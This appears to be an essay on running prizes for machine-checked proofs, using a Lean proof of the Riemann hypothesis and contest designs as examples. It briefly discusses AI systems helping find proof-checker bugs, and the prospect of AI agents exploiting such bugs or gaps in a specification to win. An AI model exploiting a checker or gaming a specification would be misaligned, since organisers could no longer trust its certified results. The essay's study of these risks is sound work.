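The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero has real part ½, apart from the well-understood zeros at negative even numbers. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, developed with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified it on four grounds:

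1. The formal statement is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people did this and obtained the same proof file.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

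Only the first step needed people to judge meaning, and they had done it before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement about 20 months earlier. The remaining steps went quickly. By the evening of the release, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules had compiled, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that one independent checker had accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

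Running several checkers is a sensible precaution for a prize. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI systems helped people find a number of bugs in Lean's central checker and in others that year. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to, but a large prize would give entrants a reason to request this. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including one by Breitner, come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

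Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof, though certified, still lacked a full explanation for human readers and recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for proving the hypothesis.

Mathematical statements are not always this safe. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such claims, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

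For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

If a Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't require the numbers to be positive, it is false and nobody can prove it, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would embarrass the organisers of a prize but cost them little. A mistake that made the theorem too easy could cost them the prize money. If they accidentally limited n to multiples of 4, for example, they would have to pay for a result that follows from an argument by Fermat.

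Longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because the theorem would be false if a definition had accidentally left out a group. But an extra entry in the list would make the theorem weaker, and the system could still prove it.

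An entry can also prove the wrong theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A prize would have to exclude such cases automatically, by comparing each entry's theorem with an official one.

Memory safety is the next best target. It means roughly that a program never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to use. It can be specified without saying what the program is for, which is why it suited the first of the HAGRID missions. But a program that does nothing is memory-safe, so a prize needs a further requirement.

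Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to supply a specification. An AI system translates a program from C into Rust and proves that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of vulnerability. The old program then serves as most of the specification. The organisers still have to decide which inputs count and what an attacker can do, and to exclude inputs on which the C program itself goes wrong, since a faithful translation would reproduce the fault. This seems one of the most suitable practically useful targets for an initial prize, though nobody has tested it in that role.

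Even here, a proof relies on assumptions about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

At the other extreme, harmlessness in an open environment is very hard to specify. A participant in the discussion of Dickson's post gives two examples from software. It's easy to state that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but much harder to state that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The second specification would have to describe everything else the program might affect.

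Safety is harder to specify when a system deals with people. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the listener, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, might work until a system optimises for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A prize is exposed to this problem because it deliberately makes its specification a target.

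### Four ways to run the prize

Organisers could write the specification themselves, leave it to entrants, settle it in a separate first stage, or pay people to attack it. The comparison below is analysis, because nobody has tested these designs against one another on safety problems:

| Design | What a machine can do | Who bears the risk of a wrong specification | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
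| Organisers fix the specification | all the scoring | the organisers, and anyone who relies on the winner | one gap affects every entry |
| Entrants write it and people judge it | check each proof | entrants whose specification the judges reject, or the organisers if the judges miss a flaw | judges run out of time or disagree |
| Judges choose a specification, then freeze it | all the scoring in the second stage | specification writers before the freeze, the organisers afterwards | someone finds a flaw after the freeze |
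| Organisers pay for harmful programs that satisfy it | check that the harmful program satisfies the specification | the organisers, but before anyone relies on it | nobody looks hard enough, or finders keep quiet |

Programmers at Devcon 5, a 2019 conference for Ethereum developers, could try both the first design and the last. In *Formally verified EVM golf and reverse bug bounties*, Livnev and Lundfall announced two challenges for their workshop. In the first challenge, participants had to write a program for managing digital tokens and prove that it met a given specification. The proven program with the lowest running cost on Ethereum would win, so a machine could do all the judging.

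A contest like this encourages entrants to exploit any gap in the specification. If the task had been the casino contract, and the only requirement had been that the balance cover the pot, the cheapest valid program would probably leave out the payment to the winner, because each payment costs money to run and the specification doesn't require one. Organisers who use this design should therefore choose a goal that experts have already formalised and criticised, as they had with the Riemann hypothesis.

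When entrants write the specifications, the specifications are less likely to share the same gap, and teams can find formulations the organisers had not considered. But a team can work for months and then learn that the judges consider its specification inadequate. A large prize would also attract people who hide weaknesses on purpose, which VerifyThis judges have had little reason to worry about.

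Some programmers are very good at writing code that looks innocent but does harm. The Solidity team (2020) announced the results of a contest for such smart contracts. The third-placed entry showed how someone could lock up a governance system by destroying a contract that the system expected to exist. Goncalo Sá noted in the accompanying commentary that developers knew a related weakness well, but not this version. Judges should expect similar tricks in specifications.

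In the two-stage design, entrants first propose specifications. The judges study them, run tests and publish their choice, then freeze it after a period for objections. The second stage rewards either the first valid proof or the best system that has a valid proof. The Riemann proof followed roughly this order by accident, with a long gap between statement and proof.

The first stage should use automatic tests as well as experts, since Lahiri reports that such tests catch flaws human reviewers miss. The judges should also watch for proposals that suit a system the proposer has already built. Paying separately for good specifications would help, because people could then earn money for finding requirements without satisfying them.

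The rules need to cover what happens if someone finds a flaw in the specification after the freeze. If the organisers refuse to pay for a valid proof, entrants have little reason to trust the freeze, but if they pay and call the system safe, they endorse a system they know to be flawed. A reasonable compromise would be to pay for the first proof that meets the published rules, state publicly that the specification was inadequate, and correct it for the next round. The prize would then be for meeting the rules, and any claim about safety would need a fresh review.

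### Paying people to break the specification

The second challenge at Devcon 5 was a "reverse bug bounty". An ordinary bug bounty pays people who find faults in a program. This one invited participants to write a program that provably satisfied the specification but was faulty in some other way. It is unclear how many tried or what they found.

In the casino example, a good entry might have been the program that pays a winner nothing, together with its valid proof and a record of one winning game. A machine could check the proof and replay the game, so a person would only have to agree that a winner should receive something. That takes far less effort than looking for the missing clause.

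Judging is harder when people disagree about whether the behaviour is a fault. If the program had paid 180, the organisers would have had to consult the legal text. *The Hydra Framework for Principled, Automated Bug Bounties*, by Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, avoids such disputes in ordinary bounties by combining several independently written versions of a program with automatic payouts. A disagreement between versions is a sign of a bug, so no judge has to interpret the behaviour. But if every version pays 200, the conflict with the legal text goes unnoticed.

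The size of the bounty for reporting a flaw also matters. Suppose it is £50,000 and the main prize is £1 million. Someone who finds a flaw and sees a 10% chance of using it to win the main prize would do better to say nothing, because that chance is worth £100,000 on average. The organisers could raise the bounty. They could also refuse to pay the main prize to systems that exploit a flaw, but that would bring human judgement back at the end.

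If nobody claims the bounty, the specification may be good or the search may have been poor. Organisers could measure how thorough the search is by planting flaws in a trial version. Suppose they plant 20, and participants find 16 of them (80%) along with 8 genuine flaws. If participants also found 80% of the genuine flaws, there were about 10, and about 2 remain. Genuine flaws may well be harder to find than planted ones, so more than 2 could remain.

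The reverse bounty would probably work best between the two stages of the third design, after the judges have chosen a specification and before they freeze it. Participants would then look for flaws in a single document, and the judges could fix the rules before the main prize was at stake. This combination is also untested.

### How much work would the judges have?

At 25 minutes an entry, about the length of a VerifyThis interview, the time grows quickly with the number of entries:

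| Entries | Time for one judge |
|---|---|
| 13, as in Prague in 2019 | 5.4 hours |
| 290, as many as OpenAI's papers with Lean code | 121 hours |
| 1,000 | 417 hours |

The last figure is more than ten full working weeks, and a panel of three would need about 1,250 hours in total. Even this is probably too low for a safety prize, since the judges in Prague evidently did not discover in a half-hour interview that the winning team's program was incorrect.

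If the specification is fixed, experts can review it once instead of reading every entry. A review of R hours takes as much time as reading 2.4 × R entries for 25 minutes each. A 100-hour review therefore saves judging time once there are more than 240 entries, and it is also far more thorough than a 25-minute reading.

AI systems make large numbers of entries likely, so a contest open to everyone could easily receive more than its judges can read. An AI system can produce a proof for a contest problem for little more than a dollar, while the 25 minutes an expert needs to judge it would cost about $42 at $100 an hour. Organisers could charge a deposit, or run the proof checker first and read only the entries that pass. If one entry in ten passes, judging 1,000 entries takes about 42 hours instead of 417. This saving shrinks as AI systems get better at proofs, because more entries will pass.

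Organisers might save more judging time by grouping entries with equivalent specifications. If 1,000 entries contained only 40 different specifications, and a machine could prove which entries had equivalent ones, one judge could read all 40 in about 17 hours. The machine would sometimes fail to prove that two specifications were equivalent, and judges would then read both.
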